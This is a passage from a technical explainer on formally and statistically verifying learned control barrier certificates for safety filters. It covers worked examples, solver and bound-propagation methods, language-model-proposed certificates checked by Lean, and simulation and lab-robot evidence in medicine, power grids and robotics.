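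Measurements can support a bound on how brakes or cameras behave, but they cannot prove it. Whether a given h satisfies the barrier inequality at every state of a given model is a purely mathematical question. A learned h has no formula that a person could check by hand, but a computer can sometimes answer the question.

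## Computer-checked proofs for learned certificates

A training loss of zero does not prove that a neural certificate is valid. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* that the loss is an average penalty over finitely many sampled states. The barrier condition may still fail between those states.

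The stopping car provides an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose that the car has a top speed of 10 m/s and brakes that deliver 5 m/s², and that training has produced this network:

h(d, v) = d − max(0, v) − 0.9 × max(0, v − 5)

Each max(0, ·) term is a ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network has two ReLUs, and the distance d feeds directly into the output. If h ≥ 0, d cannot be negative, so the safe set contains no state inside the wall.

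That leaves the barrier condition. Full braking is the best available input, because h falls as speed rises. Under full braking h changes at the rate −v + 5s, where s is the steepness of h with respect to speed: 1 below 5 m/s and 1.9 above. With α(h) = h, the network is a valid CBF if

c(d, v) = −v + 5s + h(d, v) ≥ 0

at every state where h ≥ 0. At 10 m/s and 14.5 metres from the wall, h is zero and c is −10 + 9.5 + 0 = −0.5, so the condition fails. The violations fill a small triangle of states, all faster than 9.5 m/s and within half a metre of the boundary. It takes up one part in 1,600 of the rectangle of distances up to 20 metres and speeds up to 10 m/s. If the training program draws 1,000 states at random from that rectangle, it will miss the triangle 54 per cent of the time and may report a loss of zero.

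The car can still stop in time, since it needs 10 metres and has 14.5. But h becomes negative even under full braking, so this function cannot certify that the car is safe, and a CBF-QP built on it has no solution at that state.

An engineer could find the triangle by plotting c if the system had two state variables, but with six, even an evenly spaced grid of 100,000 samples has fewer than seven points along each axis.

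### The counterexample loop

Researchers usually alternate training with a search for violations, a method known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe the usual loop:

1. A learner trains the certificate, and often a controller with it, on sampled states.
2. A verifier searches the whole region of interest for a state that violates one of the conditions.
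3. If the verifier finds such a state, the learner adds it to the training data and trains again.
4. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists, or when time runs out.

For the car, the state at 14.5 metres and 10 m/s would be added to the training data. At top speed on the boundary, the condition requires 5s ≥ 10, so retraining has to raise the weight from 0.9 to at least 1. Suppose it settles at 1.02.

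The verifier may be an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula. The engineer uses it to search for a state that violates the condition, one with h ≥ 0 and c < 0. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four outcomes. "Unsat" means that no such state exists, which proves the condition. "Sat" means that one exists, and the solver returns it for the learner to use. A timeout leaves the condition undecided. The solver dReal, which can handle sines and exponentials, sometimes returns "δ-sat", which means that a slightly loosened version of the formula has a solution and neither proves nor refutes the original condition.

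Another exact method works for ReLU networks, which are linear on each piece of the state space where the same neurons are on. The verifier only has to check a linear function on each piece, which is much easier. The car's network has two pieces, but the number can grow very quickly with the number of neurons. The gradient also jumps where two pieces meet, so the verifier has to check extra conditions there.

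None of these methods can settle every case. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1998 proof that safety verification is undecidable even for some systems with very simple motion, so no program can always give the right answer. The loop can also run for a long time without producing a valid certificate. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran FOSSIL, a widely used tool of this kind, on a linear system with eight state variables, it needed about 17 rounds on average and succeeded in eight of ten attempts.

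### Bounding a small network step by step

Bound propagation solves an easier problem than an exact solver does, and it covers many states at once. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compute linear lower and upper bounds on the barrier condition over a whole region. If the lower bound is never negative, the condition holds throughout the region. If the upper bound is negative at any point, the condition is violated there. If neither bound is conclusive, the program splits the region and repeats the check on each part, a strategy called branch-and-bound.

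The method can be applied to the car's retrained network, which has a weight of 1.02. The steepness s is now 1 below 5 m/s and 2.02 above.

1. Start with the whole rectangle. The number going into the second neuron, v − 5, lies between −5 and 5, so the neuron may be on or off. Its output is at least 0 and at most 0.5v, the line that joins its values at the two ends of the range. So h lies between d − 1.51v and d − v.
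2. Bound the steepness. The neuron adds somewhere between 0 and 1.02, so s lies between 1 and 2.02.
3. Combine the worst cases. They give c ≥ −v + 5 + d − 1.51v = 5 + d − 2.51v. At 10 metres and 10 m/s this lower bound is −10.1. The true value of h there is −5.1, so the state is outside the safe set and does not matter. But the upper bound on h is 0, so the program cannot rule the state out, and the result is inconclusive.
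4. Split the rectangle at 5 m/s.
5. Check the slower half. The second neuron is off, so h = d − v exactly and c = 5 − v + h. Since v is at most 5, c is never negative where h ≥ 0, and this half is proved.
6. Check the faster half. The neuron is on, so c = 10.1 − v + h, which is at least 0.1 where h ≥ 0. This half is proved too, and with it the whole certificate.

With the original weight of 0.9, the last step would have given c = 9.5 − v + h, and the program would have reported the violation that occurs at top speed.

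The split in this example falls where the neuron switches. A network with 64 neurons in each layer has no such convenient place to split, and the tanh neurons that Vertovec and colleagues used curve everywhere, so their program has to keep splitting until the bounds are tight enough. It divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and splits each unresolved one across its longest edge. The gradient was the main mathematical difficulty, because the barrier condition multiplies the network's gradient by the model of the machine, and both vary across a region. Vertovec and colleagues bound these products with McCormick relaxation, which derives linear bounds on a product from the ranges of its factors. A graphics card can process many regions at once.

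The proved certificate is conservative. At 10 m/s it requires 15.1 metres between the car and the wall, although 10 would be enough. A network with ten evenly spaced neurons could reduce this to 11 metres, but the program would have more neurons to bound. A more expressive network can cover more of the states that are actually safe, but it is usually harder to verify.

### What the programs have verified

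Kranzlmüller and colleagues put the bounds into the training. Their program passes whole sets of states through the network and penalizes the worst value that the bounds allow, so a loss of zero is a proof and they don't need a separate verifier. The table compares their results with those of the other methods.

| Method | Systems | State variables | Certificate | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
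| Linear bound propagation (Vertovec and colleagues) | 6 | 2 to 4 | 2 or 3 hidden layers, mostly of 64 neurons | 1.7 s to 36 min | All verified |
| Set-based training (Kranzlmüller and colleagues) | 13 | 2 to 9 | Linear for 8 systems; 1 or 2 small hidden layers for 5 | 0.5 to 19 s on average, including training | All 10 runs verified on every system |
| FOSSIL's counterexample loop (run by Kranzlmüller and colleagues) | The same 13 | 2 to 9 | Neural network | 0.1 to 48 s on average, including training | 70 to 100 per cent of runs verified, depending on the system |
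| SEEV, an exact verifier for ReLU networks (run by Henzinger and colleagues) | 1 | 6 | 2 hidden layers of 8 neurons | 50 s | Verified |
| SEEV | Same system | 6 | 4 hidden layers of 8 | 253 s | Verified |
| SEEV | Same system | 6 | 8 hidden layers of 16 | Over 2 hours | No answer |
| SEEV | Same system | 6 | 16 hidden layers of 16 | 6 s | Refuted |

Bound propagation was more than 300 times faster than dReal on two networks that both methods verified, and it verified two others on which dReal timed out. Vertovec and colleagues got these results on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. In the slowest proof, the program examined about three million regions. However, only two of their six systems have a control input, which a system needs if its certificate is to be used in a safety filter.

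The nine-variable result from set-based training is less impressive than it looks, because every certificate in that study for a system with more than three variables was a single linear layer, which has a flat boundary. The hardest system for the method had only two variables, but its dynamics contained an exponential and a squared sine. It took 19 seconds on average, while the nine-variable system took about one second. The study also chose the network and the splitting settings separately for each system. On a linear system with four variables, the linear certificate succeeded in every run, while a network with two small hidden layers succeeded in at most half of the runs under any splitting settings. The number of state variables is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless one also knows the dynamics and the form of the certificate.

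It is still a useful rough guide. Kushwaha and Biron put the practical limit at about eight state variables for gridded checks, which test the condition at regularly spaced states and allow for how much it could change between them. They describe counterexample loops as hard to scale to many state variables. For neural certificates they give a figure of about 100 variables. That figure is presumably based on certificates that researchers have trained and demonstrated but not verified, since none of the verified ones above has more than nine.

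### Certificates proposed by language models

Language models can propose certificates that are ordinary formulas, which are often easier to verify than neural networks. Nobody has to trust the language model, because a solver or a proof checker rejects incorrect formulas.

Taheri and colleagues built a system of this kind and tested it on BarrierBench, a collection of 100 problems with one to eight state variables. In 68 of them, the language model had to design a controller as well as a certificate. The system first looks up a similar problem it has already solved and asks the language model for a formula. It tests the formula on 5,000 sampled states, which eliminates most bad candidates with little computation, and passes the remaining ones to SMT solvers. If a formula fails, the language model receives the violated conditions and counterexamples and tries again.

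The system solved 90 problems with Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, compared with 41 when the same model received a single prompt and no feedback. ChatGPT-4o solved 46 with the system and 17 with a single prompt. The stored solutions seem to have helped a good deal, since Claude solved 49 problems at the first attempt. A user whose machine resembles nothing in the database would not have that advantage. The ten unsolved problems combined trigonometric and exponential terms, and the solvers often timed out on them.

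Cao and colleagues built LLM2Cert a year later to address those timeouts. When a solver cannot determine whether a condition holds, a language model writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small trusted program checks every step of the proof. The model can revise a failed proof but cannot change the statement to be proved.

In one example with two state variables, the language model proposed the certificate h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² and a controller. SMT solvers confirmed that the controller respects the input limits, that every starting state is inside the safe set and that every unsafe state is outside it. They could not confirm that h rises everywhere on the boundary, because its rate of change contains a cosine. The Lean proof uses the fact that x₁² + x₂² = 1 on the boundary. There, the controller contributes at least 1 to the rate of change, the interaction between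 the two variables subtracts at most 0.7, and the cosine term is never negative, so the rate is at least 0.3. Lean rejected two earlier attempts because of minor errors and accepted the third.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems within a limit of 40 minutes each. It also solved eight of the ten problems that the earlier system had failed to solve. It verified 57 of the 105 systems when it used only SMT solvers and 60 when it used only Lean. SMT solvers took a few seconds when they succeeded, while Lean took eight to ten minutes but could handle many systems with non-polynomial terms that the solvers could not.

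Cao and colleagues also re-examined certificates from five older methods. Those methods had accepted certificates for 19 of 51 systems under their own conditions, which sometimes ignored a small area around the target or relied on a δ-sat answer. Only 11 of the 19 met the exact conditions, including all four that came from bound propagation. FOSSIL, which had succeeded in at least 70 per cent of runs on every system in Kranzlmüller and colleagues' tests, accepted certificates for only 8 of 49 systems in this study. Success rates evidently depend heavily on who chooses the test problems. When Cao and colleagues collected 233 entries from BarrierBench and 15 papers, they kept only 80 after removing duplicates, close relatives and problems outside their scope, including 7 of the 29 with five or more variables.

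### Checking during operation

A machine visits only a tiny part of its state space, so proving the condition everywhere may be wasted effort. Henzinger and colleagues propose checking the certificate while the machine runs, only in the region it could reach soon.

Their example is a simulated satellite approaching another in orbit. Its state consists of three numbers for position and three for velocity. Ten times a second, a monitor computes all the states the satellite could reach within a chosen time, given the limits on its thrusters. If any are unsafe, the monitor finds the part of the certificate's boundary between the satellite and the unsafe states, and checks the barrier condition there, one linear piece at a time. A violation triggers a fail-safe manoeuvre. The monitor can run without information about how the controller works.

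The checks took on average less than 16 of the 100 milliseconds available per step, even for the network on which SEEV had given no answer after two hours. For the network that SEEV had refuted, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the region the satellite might reach, so many of those runs might have ended safely.

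This guarantee is weaker than a full proof because it covers only the next few seconds and relies on a fail-safe manoeuvre that works from wherever the satellite is. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may come too late if the satellite is already close to the boundary. Their monitor also predicts the reachable states from the same model a full proof would use.

### Guarantees from samples

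Statistical methods support a claim about most states rather than every state. Suppose an engineer independently draws N states not used in training from some distribution and finds no violation. If a fraction ε of the distribution violated the condition, the chance of finding no violation would be (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives ε of roughly 3/N. After 5,000 samples without a violation, the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that violations make up at most 0.06 per cent of the distribution, almost exactly the size of the flaw in the car's first network.

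The scenario approach, a method from optimization theory, extends this reasoning to samples that were also used to choose the certificate. It needs more samples when the certificate has more parameters to fit. Its standard bounds assume a convex problem, in which every local optimum is also a global one, so they do not apply to ordinary neural-network training. Testing a neural certificate on fresh samples is usually simpler.

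Conformal prediction bounds a quantity instead of counting violations. An engineer might record a learned model's largest error in each of 99 runs and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If the next run comes from the same distribution, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that its largest error will be no larger than the 95th on the list. The filter can use that 95th error as a safety margin.

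With these methods, the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of state variables, and the engineer does not need a formula for the certificate or the machine. The samples can come from the machine itself, although physical trials are expensive and establishing very small probabilities requires many of them.

But the guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplied the samples, and a safety filter tends to change that distribution. A filter intervenes near the boundary of the safe set, so an aggressive nominal controller will keep the machine there. The car's first network violates the condition at one in 1,600 states drawn uniformly from the rectangle, but at half of the states between 9.5 and 10 m/s and within half a metre of the boundary. A certificate that passed its statistical test could therefore fail routinely in a car that someone drives as fast as the filter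 allows.

Small probabilities of a violation also add up over many decisions. A filter that acts ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour. If each were an independent draw with a 0.06 per cent chance of a violation, there would be about 22 violations an hour on average. For safety-critical systems it is therefore better to treat a whole run as one sample, although each sample then takes more work to collect. An exact proof has neither problem, because it covers every state in its region, however often the machine visits it.

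### A proof about a model

The proof for the car's second network is complete, but it assumes brakes that deliver 5 m/s² and speeds of at most 10 m/s. If the brakes are weaker than that, the car can still hit the wall, as it can with a hand-designed filter.

Engineers can allow for this in the proof. LLM2Cert accepts systems with uncertain parameters and searches for one certificate that works for the whole range, and the same could be done for braking between 3 and 5 m/s². The resulting safe set would be smaller, and the proof would probably take longer. Engineers would still have to show that braking never falls below 3 m/s², and the theorem's other assumptions, such as accurate measurements and fast enough updates, would also need evidence.

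Faster verification therefore closes only part of the gap. It can show whether a learned function satisfies the barrier condition for a given model, which is already known for hand-designed filters with proven formulas, but it provides no evidence that the model describes the machine.

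## Simulation studies and what reviews of them find

Most researchers test their methods first in a simulator, and in reinforcement learning with barrier and Lyapunov functions they usually do no further tests. Kushwaha and Biron's review, revised in 2026, lists 70 studies in three tables, one for methods with Lyapunov functions, one for methods with barrier functions, and one for methods with both. The counts below are based on the test systems listed in the review for each study. A study with several test systems can count in more than one column.

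| Certificate | Studies | Standard benchmarks | Road driving or traffic | Power | Chemical processes | Medicine | Named robot or test bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov | 27 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Barrier | 27 | 13 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Both | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The standard benchmarks are pendulums, cart-poles (carts that balance a pole), grid worlds and general collections of test problems such as OpenAI Gym. Studies that don't use these benchmarks mostly use small models of wheeled robots, drones or walking robots, or an environment the researchers built themselves.

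The 16 combined methods have the most ambitious goal, which is to keep a machine safe and also bring it to its target. The table lists only simulated test systems for them. Four are cars, and the rest include two wheeled robots, a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, a two-legged robot, a spacecraft and a chemical process.

Eight entries in the other two tables list a robot or test bed that exists as hardware, such as the four-legged Unitree A1. Kushwaha and Biron mark only one of these, a Panda robot arm, as real, so some of the others may have been simulated. The tables can also leave out physical tests. They list one method with only a physics simulator, although the review's text mentions that its developers also tried it on real indoor navigation. The hardware count is therefore rough, but no entry lists a full-size vehicle, a working power grid, a chemical plant or a patient.

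The tally covers only part of the field because Kushwaha and Biron included only work that builds a certificate into reinforcement learning, and they focused more on theory than applications. They left out hand-designed filters that use no learning and certificates trained only by supervised learning.

### Violation rates and benchmarks

Some test systems, mainly pendulums, cart-poles and planar quadrotors, recur often enough for a loose comparison. On these, Kushwaha and Biron find that controllers with a hard safety filter typically had no or almost no violations in use, while controllers with a certificate only in the training reward had violation rates of 1 to 10 per cent. The reward methods also saved fewer training samples, typically 10 to 25 per cent.

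Kushwaha and Biron warn against reading these figures as a ranking. The studies use different test systems and impose different limits, and some report total reward, some the share of violations and some the number of training samples. The near-zero figure for filters is probably due in large part to the tasks. A pendulum filter enforces one or two limits and has no moving obstacles to avoid, whereas a robot in a crowd may face a dozen constraints at once.

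Kushwaha and Biron use a cart-pole as their running example and require the cart to stay within a distance p_max of the centre of its track. In the sign convention used here, their barrier function is h = p_max² − p², where p is the cart's position. They describe a filter that applies the barrier condition directly to h. But h changes at the rate −2pv, where v is the cart's velocity, and this rate does not depend on the force applied to the cart. Using h = d for the car and the wall has the same fault. As written, the filter cannot slow the cart before it reaches the end of the track. The error does not affect the results of the studies under review, but it shows how easily a barrier candidate based on geometry can be mistaken for a valid one, even for a system as simple as a cart-pole.

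To make future results comparable, Kushwaha and Biron recommend that researchers adopt Safe-Control-Gym, a free software package with a cart-pole and with quadrotors that move in one, two or three dimensions. The tasks are to hold a position or follow a path. Older collections such as DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds and OpenAI's Safety Gym were built around safe exploration. Safe-Control-Gym suits barrier methods better for three reasons:

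- It supplies the equations of motion as formulas, which a filter needs to compute how h changes. MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, does not.
- Users can set limits on states and inputs in a standard way.
- Users can add disturbances to the machine's parameters, its state or its measurements.

Only one of the 70 studies lists Safe-Control-Gym among its test systems. If more studies used it, researchers could determine which of two methods works better on the same quadrotor, but they would learn little about cars or insulin pumps. A researcher who leaves the disturbances switched off would still be testing the filter on exactly the equations it was designed for.

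### Medicine

Kushwaha and Biron write that safe reinforcement learning with Lyapunov functions guarantees that an insulin controller keeps a diabetic patient's blood glucose within a safe range. Their source, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is itself a review of 32 studies and gives a much more cautious account.

Most of those studies trained and tested their controllers on virtual patients with fixed bodily parameters, fixed meal settings and no exercise. Yu and colleagues conclude that simulations often overestimate a treatment's benefit because they leave out real-life disturbances. The safeguards they describe include narrowing the dose range, pausing insulin when glucose falls below a threshold and switching to a safer controller. They discuss constrained reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes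 these certificates, as a future direction.

It makes sense to begin with virtual patients because many of the learning programs needed more than 1,000 simulated days to find a good dosing strategy. Yu and colleagues call it unethical to let such a program experiment on a person for years without safety guarantees. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the most common simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal tests. A program that does well in the simulator still has to be tested in people, just as a drug does after animal tests.

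Yu and colleagues describe a feasibility trial in which a learned system recommended treatment for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, under strict constraints. The system's acceptability, effectiveness and safety were similar to those of the treating physicians. This result is encouraging for learned dosing, but the trial did not test a barrier or Lyapunov certificate.

By contrast, *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety theorem for an insulin controller with no learned components. It uses the Bergman model, which describes a patient by blood glucose, insulin in the blood and the delayed action of insulin on the tissues. The theorem guarantees that glucose stays between a lower and an upper limit, provided that the patient's parameters, the meals and the state-estimation errors stay within known bounds.

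The difficulty is that a pump can add insulin but cannot take it back. Near the lower limit, the controller has already stopped the pump, and the body must raise its own glucose faster than the leftover insulin lowers it. With a normal level of 100 mg/dL, a lower limit of 70 and the average patient's value of 0.028 per minute for the body's own correction, the condition is

0.028 × (100 − 70) > r × 70

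where r is the largest leftover insulin action that the design allows for. So r must stay below 0.012 per minute. A patient whose body corrects half as strongly can tolerate only half as much. This is the insulin equivalent of the car's stopping distance.

The bound on estimation errors is the weakest of the three. A glucose monitor measures only glucose, so software estimates the other two numbers with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's predictions with noisy measurements. Singh and colleagues treat three standard deviations of the filter's error estimate as a hard limit on its error. But the filter uses average patient parameters and its predictions leave out meals, so its error could exceed the limit in an unusual patient or in anyone who has just eaten.

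Singh and colleagues tested the controller on the Bergman model and on a more detailed simulator with 13 state variables, and reported that it stayed safe under varied meals and patient conditions. They have not yet tested it on patients. The detailed simulator is the more informative test because the theorem was not derived from its equations.

Kushwaha and Biron write that barrier functions have been proposed to keep surgical robots' instruments away from critical tissue. They cite *Learn From Safe Experience* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), whose method first learns the shape of the constraints. When the learner proposes an unsafe movement, the program replaces it with one that runs along the edge of the forbidden region, and the learner trains on the corrected movements. The method resembles a safety filter, but it is not a barrier function with a proof.

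Fan and colleagues compared the method with five others on three tasks that imitate surgery, including cutting in two dimensions and removing damaged tissue in three. It violated fewer constraints and succeeded more often, but a lower violation rate is a statistical result and does not guarantee safety. Researchers have since run a barrier filter with a learned model on a da Vinci research robot, including in a mock removal of a lung tumour. These tests used real surgical hardware but did not take place in an operating theatre.

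### Power grids

A short circuit on a power line can lower the voltage across a region. If the voltage does not recover within seconds, the operator may cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, a step called load shedding. Conventional relays do this by fixed rules and can disconnect more customers than necessary. Kushwaha and Biron find little work on certificates in power systems and name *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) as the most notable study.

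Vu and colleagues trained a neural network to decide how much load to shed. After a fault, the voltage had to return to 80 per cent of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90 per cent within 0.5 seconds and 95 per cent within 1.5 seconds. They subtracted a barrier term from the training reward:

B = the sum over all monitored points of 1/(V − V_min)²

Here V is the voltage as a fraction of normal and V_min is the limit in force at that moment. The term becomes infinite when a voltage reaches its limit, so Vu and colleagues argue that a reward-maximizing learner will almost surely never cross it.

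This argument has a gap, because the difference is squared and B is therefore the same at equal distances above and below the limit. When the limit is 0.9, voltages of 0.95 and 0.85 both give a penalty of 400, and a voltage of 0.7, which is much worse, gives only 25. A voltage can also end up below the limit without touching it, because the limit jumps from 0.7 to 0.8 at 0.33 seconds. A voltage of 0.75 is acceptable just before the jump and too low just after it, and the penalty stays finite throughout. Other terms in the reward penalize low voltage, which may be why the trained controller worked, but they do not rule it out.

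The tests used a standard grid model with 39 connection points (called buses) and 10 generators. The controller could shed load at three of the buses. Vu and colleagues trained it on nine scenarios, three of them without a fault, and reported its behaviour after two faults. The first was at a bus where it had trained. Without the barrier term, three buses missed the half-second limit, but with the term all four monitored buses recovered in time. The second was at a bus where it had never trained, and the version with the barrier term again did better. However, the controller could shed load at that bus, so this was a fairly easy test of how it handles unfamiliar faults.

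Elsewhere in their review, Kushwaha and Biron cite Vu and colleagues in giving voltage limits as an example of a constraint that requires hard safety, because a single violation can be catastrophic. They classify a barrier term in the reward as providing only soft safety, so the most notable study in the field uses the kind of method they consider unsuitable for the problem.

The other three power studies in the tables used a power plant model, a custom microgrid and a power-system simulation. The tables list none of them as a test on a working grid.

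### Chemical plants

There is even less evidence on chemical plants. Kushwaha and Biron write that barrier functions in reinforcement learning keep pressure, temperature and flow rates within their limits, and that Lyapunov methods bring the process to a safe resting point. They list two relevant studies. Wang and Wu (2024) added a combined Lyapunov and barrier term to the reward and tested the method on a simulated chemical process. Yao, Han and Yin (2025) used the learner's estimate of future reward as a Lyapunov function, in a design that divides control among several learners, and tested it in MATLAB, a program for numerical computing.

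Cao and colleagues (2023) studied the cooling of data centres, where the controller must also keep temperatures within limits. Their method corrects each learned command so that a Lyapunov condition holds, and they tested it in a custom environment. For process control as a whole, the review supports the claim that these methods have worked on models of plants, but its stronger claim that they "ensure safe control" goes beyond the tests it lists.

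### Kim's controlled comparisons

Most of these studies are meant to show that a new method works. Kim instead used simulation to find out when and why barrier functions fail. He kept the obstacles and controller type the same and changed the robot's physics or the rule in the filter.

Kim first tested two passively safe systems, which stay put under a zero command. One was a disc-shaped robot without inertia and with a top speed of 5 m/s, and the other was a robot arm with three joints. Kim ran 100 trials for each setting, with random starting points, goals and obstacles. Neither system collided at any of five gains from 1 to 5, or under the naive rule against overlapping an obstacle. The optimization program always found a permitted command.

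He then gave the disc inertia and limited its acceleration to 5 m/s². The table shows the percentage of trials that ended in a collision, followed by the percentage in which the program found no permitted command.

| Rule | Top speed 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, gain 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Barrier, gain 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
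| Barrier, gain 3 | 0 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 33 / 4 | 32 / 6 | 30 / 5 |
| Barrier, gain 4 | 17 / 0 | 68 / 1 | 68 / 4 | 63 / 5 | 60 / 8 |
| Barrier, gain 5 | 50 / 1 | 80 / 1 | 82 / 2 | 77 / 2 | 74 / 7 |
| Naive rule | 87 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 88 / 0 |

The gain affects the collision rate more than the top speed does. At a top speed of 2 m/s, increasing the gain from 2 to 3 raises the collision rate from zero to 31 per cent. Increasing the top speed from 2 to 5 m/s at the same gain changes it little. The same filter would look like a success for barrier functions in a paper that reported only the first two rows, and like a failure in one that reported only the fifth.

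Solver failures, the second number in each cell, never exceed 8 per cent. In the great majority of runs that ended in a collision, the program therefore kept returning commands, and an engineer relying on solver failures would have had no warning. According to the safety theorem, a run in which a permitted command always exists should not end in a collision, so some other condition must have failed in those runs. For example, the robot may have started outside the set that the barrier certifies, or moved too far between updates. Kim's figures do not separate these causes, but a further simulation could, by starting every run inside the set or by shortening the time step.

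Zero collisions in 100 runs shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the collision rate is below about 3 per cent for that kind of random course. Pooling all 1,000 runs at gains of 1 and 2 lowers this bound to about 0.3 per cent, averaged over the ten settings. Kim points out that collisions, by contrast, do prove a setting invalid for the conditions tested. He also notes that published demonstrations typically rest on 10 to 100 trials.

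His last study was the crowd test, which compared training with and without a barrier term in the reward, each with and without a CBF-QP. The robot again had no inertia. All four versions did worse as the crowd grew from 10 to 20 moving obstacles. With 20 obstacles and 500 runs for each version, the results were:

| Version | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 80.6% | 19.4% |
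| Barrier term in the reward | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary reward, with filter | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| Barrier term and filter | 90.2% | 9.8% |

Adding the filter to the ordinary controller cut collisions from 97 to 54, far more than chance would explain. Adding only the barrier term cut them from 97 to 78. If the runs were independent, chance could explain that reduction, and it almost certainly could explain the difference between 54 and 49. Kushwaha and Biron advise combining a soft barrier term during training with a hard filter during use. Kim's results clearly support using the filter but give little support for the barrier term.

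The filtered robot's collision rate of about 10 per cent is also a reason to read the near-zero rates in the review with caution, since the same kind of robot had no collisions among fixed obstacles.

### When the simulator shares the designer's model

In simulation, Kim could crash a robot thousands of times without damaging hardware. He could also remove the robot's inertia while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible with a real machine. This let him show that the naive rule failed because of inertia.

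In his simulations of the disc, the robot moves according to the same simple equations that the filter uses to predict its motion. This makes his negative results more convincing, since a filter that fails when its model is exactly right is unlikely to do better on a machine that the model describes only roughly. A good result under these conditions is weaker evidence that the filter would work on a real robot.

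Simulation can miss a modelling error when the simulator and the filter use the same model. The filter assumes that the car's brakes deliver 5 m/s², but they deliver only 4. If the engineer enters 5 in the simulator too, the filter will stop the simulated car in front of the wall every time. More runs reduce the uncertainty from random starting points and obstacles, but not the error in the braking value that every run uses.

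Learning can make the problem worse, because a program that trains in a simulator for 1,000 virtual days may come to depend on quirks of the simulator that no patient shares. Yu and colleagues warn that patterns learned from simulated data do not always match clinical reality. Vu and colleagues trained and tested their load-shedding controller on the same simulated grid. They included a fault that was absent from training, but that test does not indicate how the controller would behave on a grid that differs from the model.

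Researchers can reduce the overlap by testing on a different and more detailed model, as Singh and colleagues did, or by varying the parameters from run to run. A filter that works with brakes of anywhere between 3 and 5 m/s² has passed a harder test than one tested only with brakes of exactly 5 m/s². But the experimenter still chooses the range and can include only faults that somebody has thought of. Engineers can easily simulate the gap between commanded and actual acceleration that Alan and colleagues found on their truck, but only after somebody has measured it.

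## Experiments on laboratory robots

On a real robot, wheels slip, motors lag and sensors misread distances even if the model omits these effects. A physical trial can therefore expose modelling errors that a simulation would miss because the simulator and the safety filter share them. Researchers have tested learned safety components on physical robots since at least 2019, using machines that range from a converted Segway to a child-sized humanoid. The components often performed well, but only in a small number of trials under mild conditions.

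### A learned correction on a Segway

A Segway balances by driving its two wheels back under its own weight. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, turned one into a robot and limited how fast it could tip, with a barrier function that they wrote by hand:

h = ½(1 − cω²)

Here ω is the pitch rate, and the constant c sets the limit. Learning supplied only what their model of the machine got wrong. If the model is inaccurate, the true rate of change of h differs from the predicted rate by one term that depends on the state alone and another that multiplies the input:

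h′ = h′_model(x, u) + b(x) + a(x)u

Two small neural networks estimated a and b from recorded runs, and the CBF-QP then used the corrected rate. Estimating a and b is a much smaller learning problem than modelling the whole machine, because h′ is a single number.

The Segway had to follow a set speed profile. When the filter relied on the model alone, the Segway exceeded the pitch-rate limit. Taylor and colleagues recorded three runs, trained the networks on them and ran the profile again. This time the pitch rate stayed within the limit. In simulation they had phased in the correction over ten runs, but on the hardware they applied it at full strength immediately to make its effect visible.

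The published hardware result compares one run before learning with one after, both on the speed profile that produced the training data. It shows that a learned correction can repair a barrier filter on a real machine, but not that the repair carries over to another manoeuvre. The hardware experiment limited only the Segway's pitch rate, which doesn't stop it from falling over slowly, whereas the simulation limited the angle too. The theory also assumes that a barrier valid for the model is valid for the real machine, so learning can correct the filter's calculations but not a badly chosen barrier function h.

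### Learned barriers among obstacles and pedestrians

Six years later, *ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025) used a network to supply h itself. It follows the design described earlier, in which the network learns only a correction to the distance to the nearest obstacle. The robot builds a map of the 6 by 6 metre area around it. A large network takes each new map as input and sets the weights of a small one, which the filter can then evaluate 200 times a second. Training used no data from the real robot, only 20,000 maps from a simulated warehouse (2,500 originals plus rotated and mirrored copies), with the correct values computed by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

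The ground robot drove at a constant 1 m/s, and the filter could only steer it, at up to 0.5 radians per second. Its tightest turn therefore had a radius of 2 metres, which is the distance it needs to turn away from a long wall straight ahead. Its map extends only 3 metres ahead. This is a better test than the demonstrations Kim criticizes, in which a robot is safe because it stops under a zero command.

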